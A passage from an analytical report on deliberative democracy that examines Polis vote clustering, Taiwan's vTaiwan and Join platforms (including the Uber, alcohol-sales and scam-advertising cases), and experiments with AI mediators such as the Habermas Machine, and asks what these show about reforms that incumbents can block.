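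The ranking therefore depends on where the software draws the groups. If it put participant 4 in a group alone, the ban and insurance would nearly tie, at 0.13 and 0.15. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups in 112 conversations from the final votes, and the result matched the number Polis had reported in only 70 of them. One reason is that Polis adjusts its earlier groups as votes arrive instead of starting afresh at the end. Neither number is necessarily better, but if an organiser announces that the public falls into two camps, that number partly reflects how the software works. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, adds that principal component analysis was not made for yes-or-no data, and doubts that the clustering method suits deliberation.

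### What the votes leave out

Polis does not measure how strongly people feel. A taxi driver who fears losing their livelihood and a passenger with a mild preference each cast one vote. Small and colleagues acknowledged this gap and planned to let participants mark statements as important to them.

The votes also contain no information about who has power. In the example, compulsory insurance would come first even if participant 4, who opposes it, were the minister who had to sign the regulation. People who never hear about the conversation do not appear on the map. Participants usually join through invitations and advertisements rather than being randomly selected.

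Agreement on Polis is fairly common. Gelauff looked at 21,432 statements with at least ten votes from people other than their authors, and 81.7% had more agreement than disagreement. Vague statements are easy to agree with. In the Uber consultation, Small and colleagues noticed that several subjects with majority support became divisive when someone phrased them differently.

It is debatable whether voting on statements should count as deliberation. The typical participant in Gelauff's study cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, and fewer than one in ten are known to have returned. Voting exposes people to unfamiliar ideas but doesn't require them to defend their own. The effects researchers have measured after a weekend of discussion may not appear after four minutes of voting. In Taiwan, however, the online vote was only one stage of a longer process.

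### From a protest to vTaiwan

In spring 2014 students and activists occupied Taiwan's parliament for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China, a protest that became known as the Sunflower Movement. A community of programmers called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") played a leading part. In December Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio, went to a g0v hackathon and, according to Participedia, asked for volunteers to build a platform for rational discussion in which "the entire nation could participate". The volunteers launched vTaiwan two months later.

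The process has four stages, which g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018) calls proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Volunteers and officials first define a problem and look for the people it affects. The public then gives its opinions online, often through Polis. Officials, companies, experts and members of the public discuss the results at a live-streamed meeting, and a ministry turns them into a regulation or a bill. *vTaiwan* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, 2018), a study that Tang co-wrote, describes the aim as an evolving "rough consensus".

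Officials had the most control at the start and end of this process. In July 2014, before vTaiwan existed, Jaclyn Tsai invited every ministry to propose at least one internet-related case for public consultation. At the end of the process, ministries supplied most of the drafts, sometimes with help from academics they hired, according to g0v's *vTaiwan 議題盤點* (2017), a review of the topics up to then. The government wrote the final version in every case. Participants sometimes shaped the details, such as the limits on how much a company could raise through crowdfunding.

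Volunteers ran the middle of the process. According to notes from g0v's *2018-09-19 vTaiwan meeting* (2018), the government had no budget for it. The Computational Democracy Project's Polis case study *vTaiwan* states that a government unit runs vTaiwan, but Tang said in a conversation published on archive.tw, a collection of meeting transcripts, that the government had given up control altogether.

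That independence meant volunteers could not order officials to attend. In a 2020 interview on archive.tw, Tang said a minister's main job in vTaiwan was to make sure the right people in government turned up. vTaiwan had no such minister for five months after a new government took office in May 2016. Tang credits its survival to opposition legislators, who pressed the new premier in parliament to continue it. Tang thinks opposition parties benefit more from open government than governing parties do, so they have a reason to object when a cabinet abandons it. That gave the cabinet a small political incentive to continue the process, but not to follow any particular recommendation.

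### Uber's rules, from 2015 to 2019

Uber entered Taiwan in 2013 and competed with licensed taxis by arranging paid rides in private cars. vTaiwan used Polis for the first time in July 2015, in a consultation on Uber. Small and colleagues report close to 2,000 participants, while g0v reports more than 4,000 and Bertelsmann Stiftung more than 4,500.

The organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and recruited other participants through Facebook advertisements. About 100 people wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the software excluded people who had cast fewer than seven votes. That left 98 statements and 1,238 participants for the analysis.

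Participants formed two groups, one in favour of Uber and one against it. The group against Uber was about twice as large, according to MIT Technology Review. This division accounted for 22% of the variation in the votes. The next most important dimension accounted for 6.2% and mostly reflected attitudes to regulation. These had little to do with whether people liked Uber, so supporters and opponents of the company could want some of the same rules.

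MIT Technology Review reports that seven statements won almost universal approval. It quotes three, which called for fair government regulation, registration of private cars that carry passengers, and freedom for drivers to work with several fleets and platforms. Small and colleagues also found broad support for liability insurance and for raising taxi quality to match Uber's.

Tang presented the results at a public meeting in August, and they look much less tidy in the transcript on archive.tw than in later accounts. Tang said there were six joint recommendations, some of which contradicted each other. Early on, some participants had wanted to suspend Uber's business without an investigation, but opposition to this had grown.

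Both sides then used the results to support what they already wanted. Uber's representatives pointed out that 80 to 90% of participants hoped for new regulations, and asked for rules that would suit part-time drivers with their own cars. They objected that a firm offering rental cars with drivers needed T$5 million in capital and ten new vehicles. The transport ministry's official, who had spoken before them, argued that Taiwan's taxi law already provided the kind of regulation other countries were introducing. The official said Uber was welcome to join the taxi industry under that law, and that the ministry was already discussing a class of higher-grade taxis.

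The taxi companies were less hostile to Uber than one might expect. A speaker from Taiwan Taxi, a large fleet, compared Uber to selling marijuana through an app, but colleagues said the company would happily offer better service at flexible prices if the government allowed it. The chairman of Taipei's taxi association wanted to cooperate with Uber and supply it with vehicles. Nobody from Uber could say, when asked, which insurer provided the T$20 million of cover it advertised. In a small concession, Uber's adviser agreed to send the policy to Jaclyn Tsai's office.

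According to g0v, the government promised to put all the points of consensus into a new regulation. In October 2016 the transport ministry created a class of taxi that passengers book by app and that does not have to be yellow. Two months later the legislature raised the maximum fine for carrying passengers without a licence to T$25 million, or about US$800,000. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and returned in April with cars and drivers from licensed rental companies.

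Taxi drivers complained that this was a taxi service under another name. In 2019 the ministry responded with article 103-1 of its transport regulations, which required rental companies working with such platforms to charge by the hour or by the day. Uber objected that the rule would make its service unworkable and hurt the drivers and passengers who relied on it. Thousands of drivers protested, but the rule took effect that June, and after a grace period Uber moved its business to licensed taxis.

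| What participants agreed on in 2015 | What the rules did by the end of 2019 |
|---|---|
| Regulation should be fair | Brought Uber's rides under taxi licensing, over its objections |
| Private passenger vehicles should be registered | Kept ordinary private cars out of the market |
| Passengers need liability insurance | Made Uber's drivers carry the insurance that taxis must have |
| Taxis should become as good as Uber | Allowed taxis that passengers book by app |
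| Drivers may join several fleets and platforms | Neither the fines nor article 103-1 dealt with this |

The rules match most of these statements, but very different rules would have matched them too. Someone who liked Uber could support registering private cars as a way to make them legal, while someone who disliked it could support the same statement in the hope of getting them off the road. "Fair" meant new rules to Uber and equal rules to Taiwan Taxi. The consensus did not settle whether people could carry paying passengers in their own cars without joining the taxi system, which was the question that divided the companies.

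On that question the taxi companies won. They had to accept competition from Uber, but Uber had to use licensed vehicles. Uber kept its customers but lost its cheaper business model, and part-time drivers with private cars lost the most. The outcome was close to what the transport ministry had offered Uber at the start of the August meeting. Polis may have made it easier for the government to modernise taxis and let Uber stay, but the case is poor evidence that online agreement can overcome incumbents.

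### The alcohol bill that disappeared

The second famous case was a dispute over online alcohol sales that had lasted about four years. Taiwan's finance ministry had decided to legalise the sales, but merchants, e-commerce platforms and groups concerned about children could not agree on the rules. In March 2016 about 450 people took up the question on vTaiwan. Within weeks they recommended that only a few platforms and distributors should sell alcohol online, and that customers should pay by credit card and collect their purchases from convenience stores, where children could not easily buy any.

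By late April the government had put these ideas into a bill and sent it to parliament. Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, told MIT Technology Review that each side had been willing to give the other what it wanted but had never engaged with the other's ideas. If he is right, deliberation did what its supporters hope it can do, and it took little effort.

In May, Tsai Ing-wen became president after defeating the governing party. Her administration withdrew every bill awaiting parliament's approval, including the alcohol bill. Observers thought she wanted to set a different agenda from her predecessor's. Two years later, MIT Technology Review reported that the alcohol bill had never resurfaced.

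The recommendations failed without anyone having to argue against them. The new government had not asked for them, and 450 participants in a country of 23 million could do little to punish it for dropping them. In terms of the blocking condition, the government gained almost nothing by withdrawing this bill, but p was so small that even a minor convenience was reason enough. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, warned that if officials ignored recommendations in this way, people would come to see vTaiwan as "openwashing", a pretence of transparency.

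### Where the 80% figure comes from

Articles about vTaiwan often mention that it handled 26 cases and that 80% led to "decisive government action". The figure comes from vTaiwan. A March 2018 draft of its information page gives it for the period up to the end of February, and MIT Technology Review found it on the website that August. An earlier count, in the 2017 review of topics, was that 16 of 19 topics (84%) had contributed to such action by January 2017.

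Neither document defines decisive action. Eighty per cent of 26 is about 21 cases, and the milestones in the 2017 review suggest that these may vary widely. The milestones include an amendment to company law that parliament passed, a crowdfunding regulation from the financial regulator, principles for licensing government data, and bills that had passed only the cabinet's own review. A generous count could include the alcohol bill, since the government sent it to parliament.

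The claim grew as others repeated it. In the 2020 interview, staff from the Governance Lab, a research centre at New York University, told Tang that they regularly cited vTaiwan's "26 pieces of legislation". Tang answered that a few cases had since moved from draft to law and that the total had not changed. Noveck still wrote in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* that more than 200,000 people had helped to craft 26 pieces of national legislation. The number of people is also doubtful, because Democracy Technologies gives 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020, and people can subscribe to a list without taking part.

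Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it is weak evidence of vTaiwan's influence. Ministries proposed many of the topics, presumably because they already meant to act on them. The figure also can't show what would have happened without the consultations.

Noveck quotes a much bleaker judgement by Jason Hsu, a former opposition legislator who helped to create vTaiwan. "The platform hasn't been used for any major decisions since 2018," Hsu told the Daily Beast, an American news site. He added that legislators don't take it seriously because the government has no obligation to adopt its recommendations. The 80% figure covers the years up to February 2018, so Hsu's judgement doesn't contradict it. Tang's answers in 2020 roughly agree with Hsu about the timing. The number of cases had barely changed in two years, and the one in progress, on electric scooters, had produced an agreement among the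 people involved but no regulation.

Tang saw this as another kind of success, because the government had copied the method elsewhere. By then, officials called participation officers had used a similar process on 60 cases, most of them new. Vehicle makers, financial firms and telecoms companies could also test new technology under special rules that came out of vTaiwan discussions.

### Petitions on Join

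Most of the participation officers' cases come from Join, a government website that opened a few months after vTaiwan. Any citizen or permanent resident can post a proposal there. If at least 5,000 people support it, the responsible agencies have to discuss it and explain point by point why they accept or reject it, but they don't have to adopt any of it.

Join has reached far more people than vTaiwan, and its users are older and less technically minded. It had nearly five million users in 2018, and Tang spoke of more than ten million visitors by early 2020. Bertelsmann Stiftung counts 13,853 proposals up to June 2022, of which 289, or about 2%, reached the threshold. In one successful case, a group of businesswomen wanted to sell menstrual cups, which Taiwan had restricted for years. Their proposal gained 6,100 supporters in two weeks, and the authorities approved it in March 2017.

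Another petition called for caning as a punishment for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. More than 10,000 people voted in a Polis discussion of it. At first they split into three camps, which supported caning, opposed it, or wanted something harsher. The statements that won general support were about prevention, and by August 2018 officials were considering alcohol locks and the confiscation of drunk drivers' cars. The discussion produced proposals that a yes-or-no petition would have missed, which is one way deliberation might help a blocked reform.

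The duty to respond does not cover parliament, which matters for institutional reform. PDIS's *Directions for implementing online participation in public policy* (2015), the official rules for the website, define the responsible authorities as the cabinet and the central agencies directly below it. A petition to change how Taiwan elects its legislators could get a careful reply from a ministry, but the legislators would not have to respond.

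### Scam advertisements and the large platforms

A more recent case involved companies with much more to lose than the alcohol merchants. By early 2024, Taiwanese users of Facebook and other platforms were seeing many fraudulent investment advertisements, often with faked celebrity endorsements. The platforms earned money from these advertisements and would have to spend more to check every advertiser.

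In March 2024 Tang's ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. From the people who volunteered, it selected a group of about 450 that resembled the population and invited them to an online assembly. They talked in small video groups, where software from Stanford University managed the speaking turns. Large majorities wanted platforms to verify who paid for advertisements and to share liability for losses caused by fraudulent ones. In July parliament passed an anti-fraud law that imposed both kinds of duty on large advertising platforms.

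Four months from recommendation to law is very quick, and Tang often presents the law as a result of the assembly. But parliament had already amended a securities law in 2023 to make platforms share liability for certain fraudulent investment advertisements, and plans for a broader law were public within weeks of the assembly. In a Taipei Times commentary that April, Lo (2024) welcomed the plans and called for EU-style rules on large platforms. The ministry may have called the assembly to build support for measures it already favoured. It is unclear from the timing alone whether the participants changed the law's contents.

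The assembly's contribution is more plausible given the earlier failures. IORG's *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, a study of Taiwan's defences against foreign information manipulation, notes that major proposals to regulate digital services failed to enter deliberation in parliament in both 2018 and 2022. Critics of the second proposal feared government censorship. An assembly of ordinary people who wanted stricter rules on advertising could reassure politicians that they would not face the same reaction. Such political cover works when politicians are already close to supporting a change. Fraud was also an easier subject, since it has victims in every party and hardly anyone defends those who commit it.

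The platforms were incumbents, because they profited from the old rules and had the money to defend them, but they were not veto players. They had no votes in Taiwan's parliament, and a party that opposed them risked little at an election. The case shows that a policy reform can pass against the interests of very large firms, but the politicians who voted for it gave up no power of their own.

Enforcing the law has been harder. Taipei Times (2025) reported in April that a legislator had mocked the digital ministry for promising to have coffee with Meta, Facebook's owner, whenever a problem came up. That approach "did not work when we were dealing with fraud", the legislator said. A month later the ministry fined Meta T$1 million under the new law because some advertisements did not disclose who was behind them. The amount was trivial for a company of Meta's size, but the ministry had shown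 that it would use the law.

### vTaiwan's smaller role, and the reforms it never discussed

Volunteers still run vTaiwan. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a December 2024 consultation on AI regulation in which 104 people voted on Polis and 44 attended a workshop in Taipei. Polis sorted the voters into five groups. The Uber consultation had attracted nearly twenty times as many people, even by the lowest count. The workshop tested new ways of measuring how discussion changes opinions, so vTaiwan is now closer to a research project than a way of making law.

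Its supporters tried to give it a firmer place in government through a bill on digital communications, which itself came out of a vTaiwan consultation. The bill would have recognised citizen-led forums on questions that involve several ministries and obliged the cabinet to respond to them. This was an institutional reform, since it would have changed how the government makes decisions. Parliament did not pass it. Tang gave a technical reason in the 2020 interview, saying that the clause giving the task to the whole cabinet was out of date because both main parties had promised to create a digital ministry. Taiwan opened the ministry in August 2022, but Bertelsmann Stiftung noted the following month that the government could still refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan.

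The government has also kept the most divisive subjects away from vTaiwan. Kao argued that pension and labour reform would have been good ways to build its credibility. Wu Min Hsuan, who took part in the Sunflower occupation, regretted that nobody had tested vTaiwan on pensions and said it "needs real power". MIT Technology Review's explanation was that people who care about the digital economy are the most comfortable with digital discussion. Tang gave a more revealing explanation in 2020, saying that vTaiwan works best when ministers and legislators know little about a subject. On a new subject, few politicians have made promises to voters or allies, and few organised groups have benefits to defend.

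Retired civil servants and teachers, by contrast, knew what pension they received each month and could work out what they would lose. President Tsai Ing-wen's party had a majority in parliament and cut their pensions in 2017 despite large protests. In January 2018 it loosened the rules on overtime and rest days over the objections of labour groups. It did not need vTaiwan to pass either law. A Polis conversation might have identified cuts that pensioners minded less, but it would have recorded the same "disagree" vote from someone losing a tenth of their income as from someone losing a third.

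## What experiments with AI mediators show

Polis can rank only the statements that organisers and participants have written. An AI mediator writes new ones, so it could in principle find a proposal that suits people who reject all the existing ones. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal *Science*, reports experiments with such a mediator involving 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Most of its authors worked at the AI company Google DeepMind. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

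### How the Habermas Machine works

The system imitates a mediator who talks to each side in private, so participants never speak to each other. They join groups of about five and consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
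3. A second, much smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The software holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. It repeats the process to produce several winning statements, and the participants rank these themselves.
5. Participants write critiques of the top statement. The system drafts revised statements and selects among them in the same way, and participants finally choose between the best revised statement and the best original one.

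The simulated election tends to favour compromises. Suppose the second model predicts these rankings of three statements about the voting age.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lower it to 16 | Lower it for local elections only | Keep it at 18 |
| 2 | Keep it at 18 | Lower it for local elections only | Lower it to 16 |
| 1 | Lower it for local elections only | Lower it to 16 | Keep it at 18 |

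The statement about local elections is the first choice of only one person, but it beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins. If the statements beat each other in a cycle, the voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its narrowest win. Under this rule, near-identical statements don't split the vote, which is useful when one model writes them all.

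In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that when the researchers removed the mediator's components one at a time, the simulated election turned out to contribute most to the statements that groups endorsed. The small model, trained on thousands of rankings by earlier participants, also predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model that had not been trained for the task. Larger models have improved a great deal since, but the result suggests that a mediator needs good data about people as well as a capable model.

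### The comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each as mediator. The mediators received some training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay if the group preferred their statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

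The human mediators were amateurs, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, although participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The machine's bigger advantage was speed, as it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

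Critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, 64% to 68% of participants preferred the revised statement to the original. People may like a text more simply because they have worked on it, so another 245 participants ranked revisions that the machine had written with or without their critiques, and they preferred the ones that used the critiques.

The researchers also asked participants for their position on each question before and after the session. They measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in one set of groups, and by similar amounts in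 the other two.

Group agreement did not change when 372 participants read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. But in an exploratory analysis, views converged to a similar extent in the rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. The convergence may therefore come from mediation, whether by a human or an AI. If so, the main benefit of AI is that many more groups could afford a mediator.

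### Majorities, minorities and bias

A mediator could win high approval by writing what the majority thinks. To check whether this happened, the researchers used software to rate each text on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", and estimated how much each side's opinions influenced the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, this rose to 0.36, about a quarter more than their share of the group.

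The minority gained influence over the wording, but people's own views moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. Among rounds that began with disagreement, the original majority grew in 29 to 32%, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%. If the group then had to vote on the question, the majority's gain would matter more than the minority's influence over the wording.

The researchers found no evidence that people changed their minds because the machine's statements leaned towards one side, but this doesn't rule out a small bias. Tessler and colleagues warn in the follow-up paper that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. The simulated election would then represent those people's preferences less accurately, without their knowing it.

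Larger groups could create further problems, because the experiments had at most five people in a group. For 1,000 residents, the follow-up paper suggests 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these into ten cluster statements, and then combine those into one. Residents could inspect the result at each stage, but small errors could compound. If each of the three stages preserved 90% of a minority's weight, for example, only 0.9³, or about 73%, would remain. The paper also warns that statements designed to win approval from a very large group might be short and bland.

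### The virtual citizens' assembly

The first participants were volunteers from an online recruitment site, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. The Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that organises lotteries for citizens' assemblies, selected this second group. The participants met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and considered nine questions. They heard no experts and received no evidence, so the event included only the deliberation stage of a normal assembly.

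Exploratory analyses found some movement in a consistent direction on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strongest for prisons and asylum, and marginal for the other three. A 12-point shift on asylum in an hour-long session is large, and it turned a minority into a narrow majority. But every group used the machine, so we can't tell how much people would have moved if they had only thought about the question for longer. The researchers also measured opinions straight after the discussions, before participants returned to their usual news sources and friends.

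Views on Brexit did not change. Of the nine questions, the one on Brexit came closest to asking who should make political decisions, and most participants had probably held an opinion on it for years. Similarly, the Deliberative Polls that List and colleagues studied showed no improvement on the most prominent issues. People may be easiest to move on questions they have thought about least, but party leaders involved in fights over electoral rules have usually thought about them already.

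### Facilitators that people liked but didn't need

Several later experiments tried AI mediation on other tasks, and one used real money. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a $7,200 donation budget among charities. The groups discussed each choice in a text chat for five minutes. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the final donations, so participants had a reason to compromise.

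The first study compared small, fast models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The second tested two styles of facilitator against a condition with no facilitator. One style mainly summarised the discussion, while the other asked questions when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons. Neither style produced a significant gain in consensus. Groups may have had little room to improve, because the median agreement score was already 91 out of 100 after the first round.

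Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt that it included everyone. In the transcripts, however, turns were shared about as unequally as before, and people wrote slightly fewer messages. The facilitators also affected where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. One likely reason is that facilitators kept repeating participants' unusual proposals, which made those proposals seem more reasonable.

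The analysis of where the money went was exploratory, and one of the nine charities could look unusual for reasons that would not recur elsewhere. Still, a supposedly neutral mediator can change a result without anyone intending it. A five-point shift would matter little in many policy discussions, but it could decide a close vote on an electoral system.

### Disputes and compromises

Agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a deal. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) distinguishes consensus statements from compromises, which must leave both parties better off than they would be without a deal. When a reform is blocked, the status quo continues without a deal, and the incumbent often likes the status quo. In that case, a statement that both sides find fair would be of little use unless it also offered the incumbent something.

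Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied a situation closer to this kind of bargaining. They randomly assigned people in a dispute to an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. Some disputes had more room for both sides to gain because the parties cared about different things. For instance, one coalition party might care most about rural seats and another about a lower threshold for entering parliament, so each could give way on the point that matters less to it.

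The AI mediator reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human mediators did, and it sent more messages suggesting such trade-offs. Its advantage in helping people find joint gains was only marginally significant. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that AI can calm a dispute, but weaker evidence that it produces better deals. A calmer negotiation could help a coalition whose parties have stopped talking, but an incumbent will still block a reform if it expects to lose too much.

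### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the most demanding real-world trial, which took place during a war, from April to July 2024. The participants were more than 100 peace activists, among them Jewish Israelis, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Palestinian residents of Gaza and the West Bank. Each group first held its own online dialogue, and about 120 people then took part in a joint one.

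Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. To find common ground, the organisers scored statements mainly by their support in the group that liked them least. A statement backed by 95% of one group, 90% of another and 60% of a third would score 60%. This prevented the largest group from outvoting the others. A language model then rewrote the best ideas as clearer statements, representatives of each side reviewed them, and everyone voted on the final texts.

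The separate dialogues helped build trust. Israeli Jews had said that nobody should justify the attack of 7 October 2023, and some people worried that this would prevent discussion of its causes. In a useful piece of human mediation, the organisers and other stakeholders settled on a distinction between explaining why the attack happened and claiming it was morally right.

Every final statement had the support of at least 84% of each group. Five demands to world leaders had at least 90% support, and the most popular was for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. This level of agreement is impressive given the circumstances, but there was no comparison group, and people who work for peace are much more likely to agree than their governments are.

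Meeting the demands also depended on people who did not take part, including the Israeli government and Hamas, who could refuse a ceasefire. One demand would have given civil society a place in all diplomatic discussions, and so given the participants more influence. People agree on a change more easily when those who would have to give something up are absent, and most citizens' assemblies on electoral reform have the same weakness.

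### Statements in proportion to opinions

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a group can share. When people disagree deeply, a fair set of conflicting statements may be more informative. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) presents a method for producing such a set, in which each opinion gets space according to how many people hold it.

Suppose ten people share a 100-word summary, and nine hold one opinion while the tenth holds the opposite. Two ten-word statements would mention both views but make them look equally common. Under the proportional rule, each person controls ten words, so the majority's view gets 90 and the minority's gets ten.

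The software prompts a language model for a short statement that as many people as possible would rate very highly, then predicts each person's rating. Each person has a share of the summary's words. If the people who approve have enough words between them to cover the statement's length, the software adds the statement to the summary and removes from the pool the people whose shares it used. Otherwise, it tries longer statements, and then accepts lower ratings.

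If the model's answers are perfect, this procedure guarantees that no group misses out on a statement it was entitled to and that all its members would rate more highly than the ones they got. Boehmer and colleagues proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model makes more mistakes. In tests on drug reviews and a Polis discussion about improving a city, their tool PROSE did better than four simpler methods at satisfying users and representing them proportionally. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), no other method of this kind had verifiable guarantees of representation at the time.

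Such a guarantee would make it harder for an organiser to leave out an inconvenient opinion, and a summary that meets it could show legislators how much support each version of a reform has. But the guarantee covers only the words in a summary. If the one dissenter among the ten holds a veto, that person can still stop the reform, even though their opinion gets only ten words.

### AI delegates and simulated citizens

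Other tools predict what people would say so that people don't have to take part each time. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, interviewed 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should prefer domestic job applicants. Their software then predicted how much each interviewee would support a new policy on either subject. When they checked its predictions against positions the interviewees had already stated, 82% were right.

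In a randomised trial, 44 students used the tool to draft policies that would win broad support. Those who could listen to the interviewees' recorded reasons reported understanding other perspectives better than students who saw only the predicted support. Their policies also acknowledged more viewpoints. The trial was small and relied partly on the students' own assessments, but a similar tool could help reformers spot objections before they publish a proposal.

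Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, went further and let AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user, stores the answers, and can join discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion, may propose a statement for the group, and ranks the statements other agents propose. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

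The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. Those they wrote on their own scored 0.745 on a measure of similarity, compared with 0.649 for those based on an interview about the topic. The exact gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents that knew more about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Users could correct their agents, but only eight of 91 had ever revised an opinion.

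The platform's winning statements also tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared them with statements from a single model told to be specific. Two AI judges rated how easily a policymaker could act on each statement, on a scale from one to five. One judge gave the winning statements an average of 2.2 and the specific ones 3.9, while the other gave them 1.5 and 2.9. The judges' predictions about whether participants would accept the specific statements differed sharply. One predicted that participants would prefer them to an ordinary summary in 26% of the comparisons it could decide, and the other in 87%.

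Vague statements are a particular problem for institutional reform because an electoral bill has to specify the number of seats and the formula for sharing them out.

Models also deliberate poorly when no humans are involved. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) analysed 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 combinations of models. The agents were about as polite and willing to give reasons as human participants in a European Deliberative Poll, but their starting positions were only about a third as diverse as those in human assemblies.

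Flechtner also measured whether people's reasons and preferences fit together. Two people who agree strongly about the relevant considerations should also rank the possible policies similarly. A pair's score is 1 minus twice the gap between their agreement on considerations and their agreement on policies. For example, a pair that agrees on considerations at 0.8 but on policies at only 0.2 scores 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. If discussion halves the gap, the score rises to 0.4.

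Human assemblies raised the average score by 0.099. AI groups given detailed instructions to deliberate well raised it by only 0.029, and their score fell on some of the most contested ethical topics. In a smaller test, giving the agents personalities based on real participants made them more diverse than humans, but the score still did not improve. Flechtner tested models from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a government that consulted simulated citizens instead of real ones could mistake polite exchanges for careful deliberation.

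### What carries over to blocked reforms

Almost none of the people in these experiments could lose anything from the proposals they discussed, so L in the blocking condition was close to zero. A participant who agrees to accept more asylum seekers in an online discussion only changes their opinion, whereas a party that accepts proportional representation may lose 15 seats. The charity experiment had financial consequences, but the researchers provided the money.

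The participants had no veto either. In the original results, unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6% of groups, but more than 60% still ended with at least one member who disagreed with the others. If each member could have blocked a decision, most groups would still have failed to reach one. Changing one person's mind in every five groups is useful under majority rule, but with several veto players it helps only if that person was the last holdout.

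Real stakes would also give people a reason to mislead the mediator. In the earlier example with four veto players, party C would accept a parliament with up to 30% proportional seats, but prefers 25%. If it expected the mediator to look for a proposal that everyone could accept, it might claim that its limit was 26%. This would make the room for agreement look smaller than it was. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up paper that their system assumes sincere opinions, and that people might learn to manipulate it with practice. They call for more research on detecting or discouraging this, and leave open whether participants would act in good faith with "genuine political stakes".

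Other critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what a system should maximise involves a political judgement. Flechtner makes the more practical objection that high ratings can't show whether participants took in each other's reasons or the machine merely produced wording that nobody minded. The changes in participants' own positions suggest that more than clever wording was involved, but they don't show that people reasoned better.

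Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean full agreement. A group statement can also record remaining disagreements, and the machine's drafts are proposals that participants may change or reject. This is a good answer to the worry about forced consensus, but it also means that the machine was never meant to decide who gives way.

The trust and human relationships that AI mediation leaves out may matter more in politics than in an experiment. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the original paper, accepts its statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. In the follow-up paper, the researchers admit that private mediation does little to build trust, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice without that trust. Parties that have to rely on each other's promises after a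 reform need either trust or a way to enforce those promises.

The researchers suggest that AI could help parties negotiate the wording of legislation, perhaps in the early stages, with the hardest details left to ordinary negotiation. This seems a sensible place to start, because these systems draft well and every party keeps its veto. A laboratory experiment could test the idea fairly cheaply. One member of each group would have a veto and a sum of money that the proposed change would take away, and the others could offer compensation. Comparing groups with an AI mediator, a professional human mediator and no mediator would show whether AI helps people reach deals that someone has a reason to block.

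## From participants to voters, parties and legislators

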